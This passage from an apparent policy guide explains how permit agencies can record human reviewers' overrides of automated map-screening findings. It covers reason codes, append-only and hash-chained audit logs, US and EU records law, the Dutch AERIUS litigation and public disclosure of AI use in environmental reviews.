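| 33 m | 29% | $580 | $58 |
| 45 m | 0.3% | $6 | $0.60 |

Requiring a reason is worthwhile at 33 m even if it makes reviewers only slightly more careful. At 45 m, whether it is worthwhile depends on g, which nobody appears to have measured for permit reviewers. g could even be negative if people who have to defend their agreement become more attached to it.

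On this evidence, an agency should require a written reason for confirming a finding when sources conflict, when the distance is close to the limit, or when someone has objected. A court would also be most likely to want an explanation in these cases. In other cases, the reviewer could actively confirm the finding and tick the evidence they checked. A written reason should add something to the tool's result, such as "The 2026 photograph shows no wetland between the house and the mapped edge", rather than just "agree with tool".

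### Reason codes and free text

A *reason code* is a standard explanation that the reviewer picks from a list. A sensible list for map checks would follow the four claims behind a finding:

- the project outline was wrong
- the map layer was wrong or incomplete
- the software measured wrongly
- the encoded rule did not match the law

It would also need "other", for problems that nobody foresaw. It should not include "exception granted", which belongs in a variance.

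Reason codes take seconds to enter and are easy to count. If reviewers in different parts of a city choose "the encoded rule did not match the law" ten times in a week, someone should look at the software. In free text, those reviewers might word the same complaint ten different ways, and each might think their case was isolated.

But a code can't show how the evidence led to the result. In the invented case, "the map layer was wrong" is true, but it doesn't mention the survey, the 28 m or the reason for preferring one source. A landowner couldn't contest it, and a judge would learn little from it. Reviewers in a hurry may also choose the first code that roughly fits, so the counts can look more reliable than they are. And any vague option, such as "site conditions", is likely to end up meaning no more than "professional judgment".

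In free text, a reviewer can supply the missing connection and describe a problem the list didn't anticipate. But the quality depends on the writer, and reviewers may leave the box empty if it has no prompts. Prompts for the five parts of the rationale would help. The software could fill in the original finding, the distances and the rule, leaving the reviewer to explain why they believed one source over another, which only they know.

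An agency can use both. For the invented override, the reviewer could select "the map layer was wrong or incomplete", enter 28 m as the corrected distance, attach the survey and write one sentence explaining why the survey outweighs the maps. If reviewers keep choosing "other", the agency should read what they wrote and add the missing codes.

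## What the audit trail must record

A rationale explains why a reviewer changed a finding, and an *audit trail* lets readers check that explanation. It is the time-ordered record of what the software reported and what each person did with it. Suppose a neighbour's lawyer opens the example file three years later, after the reviewer has retired, the city has replaced its software, and the publisher has redrawn the wetland map. A good audit trail would let the lawyer reconstruct what the reviewer saw and did without asking anyone.

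### From questions to fields

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou et al., 2024) defines AI auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence to answer concrete questions about a system. Under that definition, an agency should start with the questions an outsider would ask, then choose which fields to record so that those questions can be answered.

| The stranger's question | What the trail must hold | In the invented case |
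|---|---|---|
| Where was the building to stand? | Project outline, its version and coordinate system | Outline from the site plan |
| Which maps did the software use? | Each layer's version, image date and retrieval date | Older wetland map |
| Which rule did it apply? | Version of the encoded rule and citation of the law | 30 m, setback clause |
| Which software produced the result? | Tool version; for AI, also the model version, settings, prompt and full output | Overlay tool; no prompt |
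| What did it report? | Finding, measured value and confidence score | "No conflict", 33 m, no score |
| What else was on the screen? | Conflicting sources, warnings and failed layers | Newer layer, 26 m |
| Who acted, and with what authority? | Reviewer's name and role | Reviewer |
| What did that person do, and why? | Action, rationale and evidence | Override, based on the 28 m survey |
| When did it happen? | Time of each event | See the next table |
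| Did anything change afterwards? | Later corrections, appeals and amendments | See the next table |

Designers could easily overlook the need to record what was on the reviewer's screen. If the newer layer was in the agency's database but the software never displayed it, a reviewer who confirmed "no conflict" made an understandable mistake. If the software displayed 26 m in red beside the 33 m, the same confirmation needs explaining. The trail can distinguish these cases only if the software logs what it displayed. Even then, nobody can tell from the log whether the reviewer looked at the layer.

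When a field has no value, the record should say so instead of leaving the field blank. For a plain overlay, the confidence score should read "none calculated", because a blank could also mean that the software calculated a score but failed to save it.

If a language model produced the finding, the agency has to save the output as well as the prompt and the model version. The Department of the Interior (2026) warns in its policy on generative AI that the same input may yield different outputs. Someone who reran the prompt three years later might get a different finding even from the same model, and the vendor may have withdrawn that model by then. If an AI agent ran the GIS steps, the trail must also list them. Any explanation the model drafted should go in a separate field from the reviewer's rationale.

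The audit trail must record the reviewer's role as well as their name, because a name alone doesn't show that they had the authority to override a finding. Permitting software may also let one employee enter a decision for another, as Oracle's does, so the trail must name both the person who made the decision and the person who entered it.

### The invented case as a series of events

With invented dates added, the trail for the invented case could look like this:

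| Entry | Time | Who | Event | Kept with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 09:10 | Landowner | Submits the site plan | Building outline |
| 2 | 2 March, 09:12 | Screening tool | Measures 33 m and reports "no conflict" | Tool and rule versions, copy of the older map |
| 3 | 4 March, 14:05 | Reviewer | Opens the newer layer, which gives 26 m | Copy of the layer, image date, classifier version |
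| 4 | 4 March, 14:20 | Reviewer | Rejects the finding and requests a survey | Rationale |
| 5 | 23 March, 10:30 | Landowner | Files a site survey giving 28 m | Survey |
| 6 | 24 March, 11:15 | Reviewer | Overrides the finding in entry 2 with "inside the setback" | Corrected distance, rationale, link to entry 5 |
| 7 | 26 March, 15:40 | Permit official | Refuses the permit | Decision letter |
| 8 | 27 March, 09:05 | Reviewer | Corrects the survey date given in entry 6 | Old date, new date, reason |

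Many systems would keep only the latest state of the file, such as "inside the setback, 28 m, permit refused". That record is accurate, but it omits that the tool had cleared the house and that the landowner waited almost three weeks for a survey because two maps disagreed.

The order of events is evidence of why a result was changed. If the reviewer had entered the override on 20 March, three days before the survey arrived, the survey couldn't have been the reason, even if the reviewer cited it in the rationale. A supervisor's instruction to change a result would also raise a question about the reason if it came an hour after a phone call from the landowner, but the trail would include the call only if someone had logged it.

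### Why a link to the map is not enough

Saving a link to the map service is the easiest way to record a layer, but the link opens whatever version the publisher is showing today. Suppose the publisher corrects the older wetland map in June and moves the edge to 28 m from the house. Anyone who follows the link in July will measure 28 m, and the 33 m in entry 2 will look like a software fault. Another reviewer who had reasonably confirmed a finding from the old version would now seem to have ignored an obvious conflict.

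Newer tools make it more likely that the same query will give a different answer a week later. ExecutiveGov reports that PermitAI's toolkit, for example, pulls live data. Each publisher can change its data without telling the permit office.

A *snapshot* is a fixed copy of the data as they stood when the software used them. For a distance check, it should include the map shapes, so that someone can repeat the measurement, and an image of the screen, so that someone can see what the reviewer saw. Both are needed because a screenshot is too coarse for checking a margin of 3 m, and the shapes alone don't show that a label covered the wetland's edge.

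The snapshot has to extend beyond the setback. If the agency saved only the wetlands within 30 m of the hypothetical house, the copy of the older map would be empty, and nobody could confirm the 33 m distance. A copy of everything within, say, 100 m would show the nearest wetland edge and allow for map error. The agency should also save the boundary of the copied area and record whether the wetland layer covered all of it, because otherwise a blank space could mean either dry land or missing data.

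The federal action plan for permitting technology covers part of what the audit trail needs. In it, the Council on Environmental Quality criticises packing complex analysis into a PDF without the original data. It says agencies can improve on this by preserving a file that defines the area they analysed for each resource, "along with reference to the geospatial data layers used". A reference is enough if it names an exact version and the publisher keeps old versions. If either condition fails, the agency has a record of the area it analysed but not of the data it used. The plan is stricter about modelling, where it calls for agencies to preserve a machine-readable version of the analysis, with notebooks and datasets in their native format where applicable.

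The plan also says case management relies on an "event store", a repository of data on each step in a review. It could hold the eight entries above, but the council wants it mainly for tracking progress and improving performance. An event store built for that purpose might record "wetland check complete" without the finding or the override. A separate requirement on administrative records is more helpful because it calls for agencies to automate storage throughout the analysis, so that they can answer records requests and lawsuits.

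### Adding entries without overwriting them

Suppose the software lets the reviewer edit entry 2 directly, changing 33 m to 28 m and "no conflict" to "inside the setback". The file now reads as though the tool had produced the corrected result. The landowner can't see that a person changed it, and the agency can't count the tool's errors.

An *append-only* log prevents this. Staff can add entries but can't edit or delete them, and an entry that replaces an earlier one points to it. Entry 6 replaces the finding this way, and entry 8 corrects a typing mistake the same way. The main screen can still show only the current result, as long as the history remains available.

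Append-only permissions stop ordinary users from changing or deleting entries, but a database administrator can usually get around them. *Hash chaining* makes such tampering detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

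In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. If eₙ is the content of entry n, H the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the fingerprint of entry n is

hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

The first entry uses a fixed starting value. If someone later changes the 33 m in entry 2, its recalculated fingerprint no longer matches the stored h₂. Replacing h₂ only moves the mismatch to entry 3, whose fingerprint covers the old h₂, and so on down the chain. An entry can also include the fingerprint of a snapshot or survey, which makes changes to a large file detectable without storing the file in the log.

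An administrator who controls the whole log can still change entry 2 and recalculate the fingerprints from h₂ to h₈, producing a consistent chain. Deleting the last two entries also leaves a consistent chain. The agency therefore has to put the latest fingerprint somewhere it doesn't control, such as with the state archive. It could also print the fingerprint on the decision letter, which gives the landowner a copy. A rewritten chain would then no longer match the outside copy. But if the agency deposits fingerprints once a month, someone can still alter a new entry without detection before the next deposit.

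Even with an outside copy, the chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since the deposit, not that they were true. A reviewer who writes "survey gives 31 m" when the survey gives 28 m has created a permanent false entry. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or a colleague using the reviewer's password. The clock may be wrong too, although a dated deposit proves that the entry existed by that date.

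A small permit office might get most of the benefit of hash chaining more simply, by removing editing rights to the log and sending a nightly copy to another department. Hash chaining is more useful where the people who run the database also have an interest in the permits, or where lawsuits are common.

### Fitting the record into the federal standard

CEQ's *NEPA and Permitting Data and Technology Standard* (version 1.2, 18 August 2025) is the obvious starting point for a federal agency that wants to share its records. It encourages agencies to adopt its structure but doesn't require them to collect or report new data.

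The record of a particular review would go mainly into the decision payload, which already holds the finding, and the *case event*, which records a step in the process.

| Item in the audit trail | Closest place in the standard | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Decision payload, "Response" | A separate field for the measured value |
| Confidence score | None | A numeric field |
| Model version and prompt | None; possibly "Data Annotation" | Fields for each |
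| Action and time | Case event, "Event Type", "Outcome" and "Event Date" | A link to the finding concerned |
| Reviewer | Case event, "Assigned Personnel" | The person who actually acted |
| Rationale | "Data Annotation" or a linked document | A field for the reason alone |
| Map data and image | GIS data container and map container | A rule that the agency must save copies |

"Response" holds the text the evaluation system returned, so the tool's "no conflict" naturally goes there. A reviewer who typed "inside the setback" in that field would replace the finding the trail should preserve. The reviewer could put a rationale in "Data Annotation", which holds additional context, but CEQ doesn't mark that field as a suggested requirement, and free text is hard to count.

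According to CEQ's *Integration and Relationship Among Entities*, one process or decision element can have many decision payloads, and one process can have many case events. An agency could therefore store the tool's finding in one payload and the reviewer's result in another, and record the override as a case event. However, the listed properties don't link these records. A case event can refer to a process, a document or a parent event, but it has no property for the payload it changed, and a payload has no property for the one it replaces.

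The published list has no dedicated override field. Agencies may add fields, and an override needs at least four: the action, the identifier of the earlier payload, the person who acted and the reason code. Agencies should check the current technical version before creating these. The General Services Administration's *Developer Resources* points to a toolkit on the code-sharing site GitHub, which includes the standard in several machine-readable formats and scripts for checking an agency's implementation. CEQ also rarely specifies what values a field may contain, so one agency might record "override" where another records "manual change", making their records hard to compare.

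Every entity in the standard also has six provenance properties: the record's version, source agency, source system, last update date, owning agency and retrieval time. They are meant for data that move between systems, so they record details such as which office sent the wetland layer and when, but not how anyone drew the wetland's edge. A record marked "version 3" doesn't contain versions 1 and 2, so the agency has to keep those itself.

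### Tracing a map's history

*Provenance* is the recorded origin, version and processing history of a piece of data. Two general standards can describe it in more detail than CEQ's six properties can.

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard published in 2013, divides a history into *entities*, *activities* and *agents*. An entity is a thing such as a map or a finding. An activity uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. In the invented case, the screening activity *used* the building outline and the older map and *generated* the finding. The override activity used the survey and generated the result "inside the setback". The reviewer was *associated with* the override activity and *acted on behalf of* the agency. That result is a *revision* of the original finding.

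These links let a program trace an error in either direction. If the classifier behind the newer layer is found to be faulty, the agency can retrieve every finding that used the layer and every determination that relied on those findings. PROV has no built-in category for "override" or "confidence score", so an agency would have to define those terms itself. PROV also describes data without storing them, so even a perfect record can point to a map that no longer exists.

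ISO 19115, the international standard for describing geographic data, covers a map's history before the permit office receives it. Its *lineage* section can list a layer's sources and the steps used to produce it, with dates and the people responsible. For the older wetland map, it might list the original photographs, the tracing and the conversion to digital form. For the newer layer, the publisher could name the images, the classifier version and the method for turning classified pixels into a boundary. But a publisher can also write just one general sentence about lineage, which may be of little use to the reviewer.

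The two standards connect at the step where the tool loads the map layer. ISO 19115 metadata records why the edge is where it is on the map, and PROV can link the map to the finding, the survey and the override. CEQ intends its own standard to supplement existing ones, including ISO's, so agencies don't have to choose between them.

### An early permit system that logged corrections

In 2024, Waltersdorfer and colleagues described a system meant to make a federal agency's environmental permit documents easier to search. It combined two machine-learning services with two other services and an *ontology*, a structured vocabulary of terms and their relationships. The software read the PDFs and suggested entries, such as the operator's name and the applicable law, which users could correct.

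The log recorded version numbers, times, completion states, confidence values and whether a user had corrected an entry. To decide what to collect, the project's partners wrote down the questions they wanted to answer and refined them over several rounds. The people who ran the system wanted to find patterns, such as which kinds of entry users corrected most often, while the legal analysts wanted to examine single runs. Neither group could be expected to have much technical knowledge, so both got a screen with ready-made queries and the option to write detailed ones.

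A permit office needs an audit trail that can answer a neighbour's question about one house and show a manager whether reviewers keep changing findings from the same GIS layer. If the log records both the confidence value and the correction for each finding, the manager can also check whether the confidence values are well calibrated, although corrections are a poor measure of error if reviewers miss most mistakes.

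The case is limited evidence, partly because the system extracted facts from existing permits and didn't screen new projects against maps. The artefacts Waltersdorfer and colleagues list include the fact of a correction but not the reason for it. They acknowledge that the experience may reflect selection and observer bias, and leave a full evaluation of their method to future work.

### What US records law requires

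The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make and keep adequate documentation of their decisions. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) oversees how they do it. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, explains when prompts, outputs and audit trails count as federal records.

Whether material from an AI platform is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether staff relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system. Using the platform doesn't create a record by itself. An AI finding that a reviewer confirms in the permit system is therefore very likely a record, while a finding the agency never acts on probably isn't.

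A rejected finding is a harder case. The better view is that the reviewer acted on it by examining it and asking for a survey as a result, though a records officer might argue that the agency didn't act on it. An override is clearer, because no one can understand the new result without the old one.

NARA says that keeping an audit trail inside an AI system doesn't by itself make it a record, but that it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. That could be too late for a permit log, because the agency may not know the log matters until a neighbour complains, and by then it may have deleted the log as a non-record. An agency can avoid this by deciding in advance that the log is part of the permit file. NARA's factors support this, because agencies must also keep material they need to meet their legal obligations.

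Federal agencies may destroy records only under a schedule that NARA has approved. Two of the general schedules are risky for overrides:

- A *transitory* record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for legal or financial obligations. Staff can destroy it when they no longer need it.
- An *intermediary* record is one that staff use to create a later record. They can destroy it once the later record exists.

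An office could treat the tool's "no conflict" finding as a record intermediary to the determination and delete it the day the official signs. The file would then record the override but not the finding that was overridden. An agency could avoid this by following NARA, which says that the schedule for an AI product is the one that applies to the finished work, whether or not AI was involved. An agency can also have its own schedule. Southeastern Power Administration's *Environmental Retention Program* (2025), for instance, covers records that demonstrate compliance with NEPA and several other environmental laws. A permitting agency could name findings, snapshots and overrides in such a schedule and keep them as long as the permit file.

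When an agency uses cloud software, it may be unclear whether the findings and logs stored there are federal records. NARA says an agency hasn't necessarily "received" information that sits passively on a third party's platform. Information held by a vendor working under contract for the agency may be different, because contractors can also create federal records. To avoid this uncertainty, the contract should require the vendor to export every finding and log entry to the agency's own system, including when the contract ends.

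The National Park Service (2015) has long told its staff to build a *decision file* during a NEPA review, containing the substantive material they considered, including data on natural and cultural resources. The same advice suits map findings, because a snapshot of them has to be taken during the review.

### State law and the EU AI Act

State law would govern the records in the invented case. In Washington State, where Seattle ran its pilot, a public record is any writing about the conduct of government that a state or local agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, whatever its form. In *O'Neill v. City of Shoreline* (2010), which arose from a resident's request for an email, the state's Supreme Court held that this includes *metadata*, the embedded information about an electronic document's history. A city in Washington could hardly argue that a log of changes to a permit finding is outside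 the law merely because it is metadata.

Washington's preservation rules also require agencies to keep electronic records in a usable, searchable electronic format. A printout normally isn't a substitute, so a paper map in the permit file would not replace the digital one. But the public records law doesn't require an agency to create a record that doesn't exist. If the software overwrites the 33 m value without saving it, a landowner who asks for it may learn that there is nothing to disclose.

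Texas appears to take a similar approach to AI. Godbout's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping* reports that the Texas State Library and Archives Commission has reminded agencies to classify, retain and manage AI-assisted records like any others.

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a log from the start. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. However, few map checks used in permitting would count as high-risk.

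Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a map check, the equivalents would be the time, the layer, the building outline and the reviewer. The list doesn't include the reviewer's reason or the result the reviewer replaced. Keeping logs for six months would also be short for a permit, because neighbours may not notice a mistake until construction begins a year later.

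### Storage, privacy and protected sites

The cost of saving everything depends mostly on how the agency does it. At the earlier volume of 1,000 applications a month with 22 findings each, the agency would save 22,000 findings a month. We assume that storage costs $0.03 per gigabyte per month.

| Method | New data per year | Monthly cost of holding one year's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MB extract and screenshot for each finding | 528 GB | About $16 |
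| Whole 2 GB layer for each finding | 528,000 GB | About $15,800 |
| Each layer version once (50 layers, 12 versions a year) | 1,200 GB | About $36 |

The sizes and price are assumptions, and detailed aerial photographs could take far more space. Still, an agency that saves each layer version once, plus a small extract for each finding, would pay little for storage. It would probably spend more on staff time to organise and search the records and to remove protected information before release.

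Privacy is a better reason to leave things out. Waltersdorfer and colleagues argue that an agency shouldn't collect everything it can, partly because of privacy and partly because too much detail can hide what matters. An audit trail needs to include the reviewer's official actions but not every mouse movement, which would reveal little about the evidence and could turn the log into a tool for monitoring staff.

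An append-only log also makes it hard to remove something that should not have been recorded. Suppose the reviewer writes in the rationale that the landowner needs a ground-floor bedroom because of an illness. Deleting that sentence from the log would break the chain. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its fingerprint in the log. The agency can then delete the text, if the law allows, without breaking the chain, and add a new entry recording who removed it and why.

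Findings about protected places are harder to record because the location used as evidence must also be kept secret. Federal law restricts the release of information about many archaeological sites, and publishing the position of a rare bird's nest could attract collectors. CEQ's standard leaves the handling of sensitive data to each agency's policies. The standard includes a public access field for documents and case events, but not among the published properties of the decision payload. A finding such as "120 m from a burial site" could therefore enter a public system without being marked as sensitive.

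Removing the coordinates doesn't hide the burial site. Distances from three known points that aren't in a straight line fix a single location, so three neighbours who compared their findings could locate it. The public version should give only the result, such as "further review required", and the distance should stay in a restricted file.

A public fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the restricted file could let a judge check later that nobody had changed it. But if the fingerprint covered only the coordinates, the location would be easy to recover. An area of 10 km by 10 km contains only 100 million one-metre squares, and a computer could calculate the fingerprint of each one until it found a match. To prevent this, the agency has to add a long random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint, and keep that number secret too.

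If an office still has to store less, it should cut the snapshots before the version numbers. A house 300 m from the nearest mapped wetland may not need its own snapshot, but every referral, override, close result and randomly sampled finding does. Every finding, however easy, should still record the versions of its layer, rule and software. These take a few dozen bytes, and without them an agency that discovers a threshold entered in feet instead of metres would have no quick way to find the other houses affected.

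## How override records hold people and agencies to account

In the invented case, the file shows who changed the finding, when and why, but that doesn't mean anyone has to answer for the change. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines *accountability* as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or journalist, or a body, such as a court, parliament or audit office.

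A log supplies only the explanation. Bovens separates accountability from transparency because an agency can open its files without anyone in particular having to examine them. He also treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, although the forum doesn't have to impose any. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity.

Suppose the reviewer writes that the 28 m survey outweighs both maps. That rationale is only information unless someone can ask whether the surveyor measured from the right wall. An appeal board that can ask this, and can send the permit back when the answer is poor, makes the reviewer and the agency accountable for the rationale.

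### Who can use the record

| Forum | What it can usually obtain | What it can do | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The whole log | Question, retrain or discipline the reviewer, or change the process | Faults in the supervisor's own instructions |
| Appeal body, at the request of an applicant or neighbour | The permit file and the evidence each side submits | Reverse the decision or send it back | The same error in other files |
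| Court | The record that the agency files | Set the decision aside | Errors nobody sues over |
| Auditor | A wide range of files, including those without complaints | Test samples, publish results, recommend changes | Errors that need evidence from outside the files |
| Public and press | Published records and those released on request | Criticise officials and press them to act | Anything the agency withheld or never recorded |

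Who is judged depends on the forum. A supervisor judges the reviewer, while a court judges the agency's decision and seldom cares which employee made the mistake. If a court sets aside a permit because of a false "no conflict" finding, the landowner who relied on it may suffer more than anyone at the agency.

Appeals mostly correct errors that hurt the applicant. A neighbour can contest a false "no conflict" finding only if the law allows it and the neighbour hears of the permit in time. An auditor can investigate without a complaint but usually can't enforce a recommendation. Bovens describes a chain in which the audit office exposes a problem, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. In a city, the auditor's report might go to the council, which controls the planning department's budget.

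### AERIUS and the Dutch Council of State

A Dutch dispute over farm permits shows how much a forum needs to know before it can judge a decision based on software. Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry settles on land and damages habitats such as bogs. Levels were too high in 118 of the 162 Dutch Natura 2000 sites, which EU law protects. Permits for farms, roads and housing had stalled because each project needed a complex and costly assessment.

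In July 2015, the government introduced a national programme with one shared assessment. The programme forecast how far nitrogen levels would fall and let authorities allocate part of that fall to new projects. Authorities had to use AERIUS, software that calculated how much nitrogen a project would deposit on each site. A project that deposited up to 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year (about 0.7 grams) needed neither a permit nor a notification. A project above that amount but within a limit, which was 1 mol or lower, needed at most a notification. Projects above the limit needed a permit.

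That December, the province of Noord-Brabant granted permits to six livestock farms whose nitrogen emissions reached two peatland sites. Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a conservation group, appealed to the Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest general administrative court. It argued, among other things, that outsiders could hardly see the forecasts and calculations behind AERIUS.

On 17 May 2017, the court largely agreed on that point in Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017). It recognised that the software made decisions more efficient, but found that people affected by them might face a "black box". If they couldn't check how the province had reached a decision, they would go to court on unequal terms. The ministers responsible for the programme therefore had to publish its choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and on their own initiative, in a form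 outsiders could use. The material had to let challengers, or experts they hired, assess it and dispute it with reasons, and let the court test whether the decision was lawful.

According to Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, anyone could open AERIUS on a public website, which also offered 190 factsheets. But outsiders lacked the basis for many of the numbers. Benhadi lists ten gaps that the court identified. For example, the ministers had not shown where they got the percentages of farms expected to close, or how much voluntary changes in animal feed would reduce nitrogen.

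The exemption for very small amounts had a similar gap. The province said all the exempt projects together would add less than 4 mol at 95% of the sites and no more than 7 mol at the rest, but the calculations weren't public. Because the files were large and complex, officials had explained them orally at a meeting in July 2016. Staff from the ministry, the national environment institute and the foundation that advises the court attended, but nobody had invited the conservation group. The slides didn't contain the calculations. The Raad van State concluded that neither the group nor the court could check the province's claim.

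None of this meant that the software calculated wrongly. The court rejected some of the group's other objections, including one to the method of monitoring nitrogen levels. RIVM, the environment institute, which had taken over managing AERIUS, found that the software worked correctly, but a challenger can't test an operator's assurance without the inputs. A later ruling by the Raad van State (2018) summarised the 2017 decision as requiring further support for *some* of the choices, data and assumptions, a narrower criticism than "black box" might suggest.

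The disclosure duty built on earlier cases about noise models, including a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen. The minister had not supplied the model's x, y and z coordinates, arguing that attaching them wasn't customary, that there were too many, and that the challengers' expert could have made an appointment to see them. As Benhadi recounts, the court ruled that the minister had to attach the data. If the files were too large, the minister could publish them digitally and refer to them in the noise report. If that was also impossible, the minister had to state in the report where people could inspect them. The same order would work well for the map snapshots behind a GIS finding.

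Benhadi also cites a 2014 case in which someone entered a correction that the noise rules didn't allow. The program ignored it, so the result was unaffected. A log of inputs alone would have made the result look wrong. An override record has the same weakness if it shows that a reviewer typed 28 m but not whether the software then recalculated the finding.

The permits were eventually overturned for a different reason. After a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the Dutch court held in Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019) that authorities could not base permits on the programme's assessment. EU habitats law requires the benefits of protective measures to be certain when the assessment is made, and the programme had counted benefits that were only expected. The province had to decide the six applications again, and the exemption for small amounts also lost its basis.

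By the start of 2018, authorities had granted 4,621 final permits under the programme, according to a document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Permits that could no longer be appealed generally stayed in force, so the court's judgment affected them far less than it did the six that the conservation group had challenged.

Disclosure also achieves little if nobody uses the material. In a 2018 case about a new road, the official air-quality tool showed too many days of heavy particulate pollution at some points near a motorway, but didn't count those points when testing for compliance. The challengers didn't specifically object to leaving them out, so the Raad van State assumed the exclusion was correct.

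Dutch law may develop further. De Poorter and Goossens argue in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* that courts need to examine the substance of decisions more closely as human involvement declines. The government has also asked, through Internetconsultatie.nl, whether to add rules about algorithmic decisions to general administrative law.

### The record rule in the United States

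In the United States, a court usually sees only what the agency puts in the administrative record. The leading case is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), in which residents challenged federal funding for a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. The law barred the route if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, but the transportation secretary had made no formal findings explaining why there was none. His department defended the decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit.

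The Supreme Court held that the affidavits were not an adequate basis for review. Judges had to use the full record that was before the secretary when he decided, a principle now called the *record rule*. Under this rule, an agency can't justify a refusal with a survey it ordered afterwards, and a challenger usually can't introduce a new survey to show that the agency was wrong.

The Court added that judges should normally avoid questioning officials about how they reached a decision. If the officials made findings at the time, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour to question them. If they made none, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision. A reviewer who writes down the reasons for an override when making it is therefore less likely to have to explain it in court later.

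It's less clear whether the override log was "before" the agency. The agency compiles the record, and judges presume it is complete unless the challenger shows otherwise. Suppose a federal agency had refused the permit in the invented case. Its lawyers might file the survey and the decision letter but omit the original 33 m finding, arguing that the official who signed the letter never saw it. The landowner could reply that the official relied on the reviewer, who did see it, and that courts often count material the decision-maker considered indirectly.

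The agency might also claim *deliberative process privilege*, which protects internal advice and discussion before a decision so that staff can speak candidly. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that deliberative documents are generally not part of the record. The appeals court for the western states ruled similarly in *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2023). Under these rulings, an agency normally doesn't have to list the deliberative documents it leaves out, so a challenger may never learn that an override log exists. Evidence of bad faith can change this, but that evidence is hard to find without the log.

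Most override logs contain both facts and deliberation, so neither side's general argument fits the whole log. "33 m, no conflict" is a measurement result, and the privilege generally doesn't protect purely factual material. The reviewer's private message to a colleague, "I'm not sure I trust this surveyor", is much closer to the candid discussion that the privilege protects. The rationale begins as a subordinate's advice, but an agency that expressly adopts it in the decision letter can hardly withhold it as advice.

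An agency could claim privilege even over the factual part of the log, arguing that the list of layers a reviewer opened reveals how the reviewer was thinking. The stronger argument is for disclosure, because a court can't tell whether the agency dealt with the contrary evidence unless it sees the original finding and the conflicting layers. Agencies can avoid much of the dispute by keeping findings, actions and reasons in one part of the log, which always goes into the record, and informal discussion somewhere else.

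People can also request the log under the Freedom of Information Act, but an agency can claim the same privilege. In 2021, the Supreme Court let federal wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions that concluded a proposed rule on cooling water at power plants would jeopardise protected species. The Environmental Protection Agency later changed the rule, and the final opinion found no jeopardy. An agency might rely on that case to withhold an early adverse finding that a reviewer later replaced. But a map tool's output is a measurement, not advice like the experts' provisional views in those drafts.

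The rules on AI in environmental reviews are less settled than these older rules on records. Beveridge & Diamond, the law firm that expects project opponents to exploit doubts about AI, cites a recent example from outside permitting, in which commenters attributed errors in the federal "Make America Healthy Again" health report to AI. Someone challenging an environmental review in court could make a similar accusation, but proof that staff used AI wouldn't by itself make a permit unlawful. The challenger would have a stronger case if they showed that a particular finding was wrong or unsupported and that the record contains no sign that anyone checked it.

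### Disclosing the use of AI

People can't request the log of an AI tool they don't know about. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center wants agencies to disclose when they use AI in environmental decisions and to keep human experts responsible for legal and scientific judgments. It also wants the public to have the same information as agencies and developers. It doesn't oppose the tools altogether, and thinks a searchable collection of past reviews could help agencies and the public.

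The centre's concerns come partly from a webinar on PermitAI, where the presenters acknowledged that the system doesn't track whether the past reviews it draws on have ended up in court, been found legally inadequate or relied on outdated information. A drafting tool could therefore reuse a paragraph from a review that a judge has already rejected. Federal staff were already testing their tools, but most of the public-facing ones were not yet available.

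Federal policy puts more weight on publishing the rules than on labelling individual decisions. The Council on Environmental Quality expects published screening logic to help developers and private companies design projects with fewer impacts. But the ten capabilities it lists don't include telling the public that AI contributed to a particular review. Agencies such as Interior publish inventories of their AI uses, which identify the tools but not the permits they affected.

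Agencies can object that the official who signs a decision is responsible for it whatever software staff used, and that a label might cast suspicion on sound work. The objection is reasonable when the label is a bare statement such as "AI assisted this review", which gives a neighbour nothing to check. That statement would also be misleading in the invented case, because the 33 m figure came from a plain overlay, not AI.

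A more useful notice would list each automated finding that affected the decision, whether a reviewer changed it, and where to get the data. For the invented house, two sentences would be enough: "Screening software measured 33 m on an older map and reported no conflict. A reviewer changed the result after a survey measured 28 m."

### What an override rate cannot show

Auditors and journalists who obtain the logs will probably start by counting overrides. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 "no conflict" findings and reviewers override 30. That rate of 3% is compatible with very different situations:

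| | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Correct findings wrongly changed | Overrides | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
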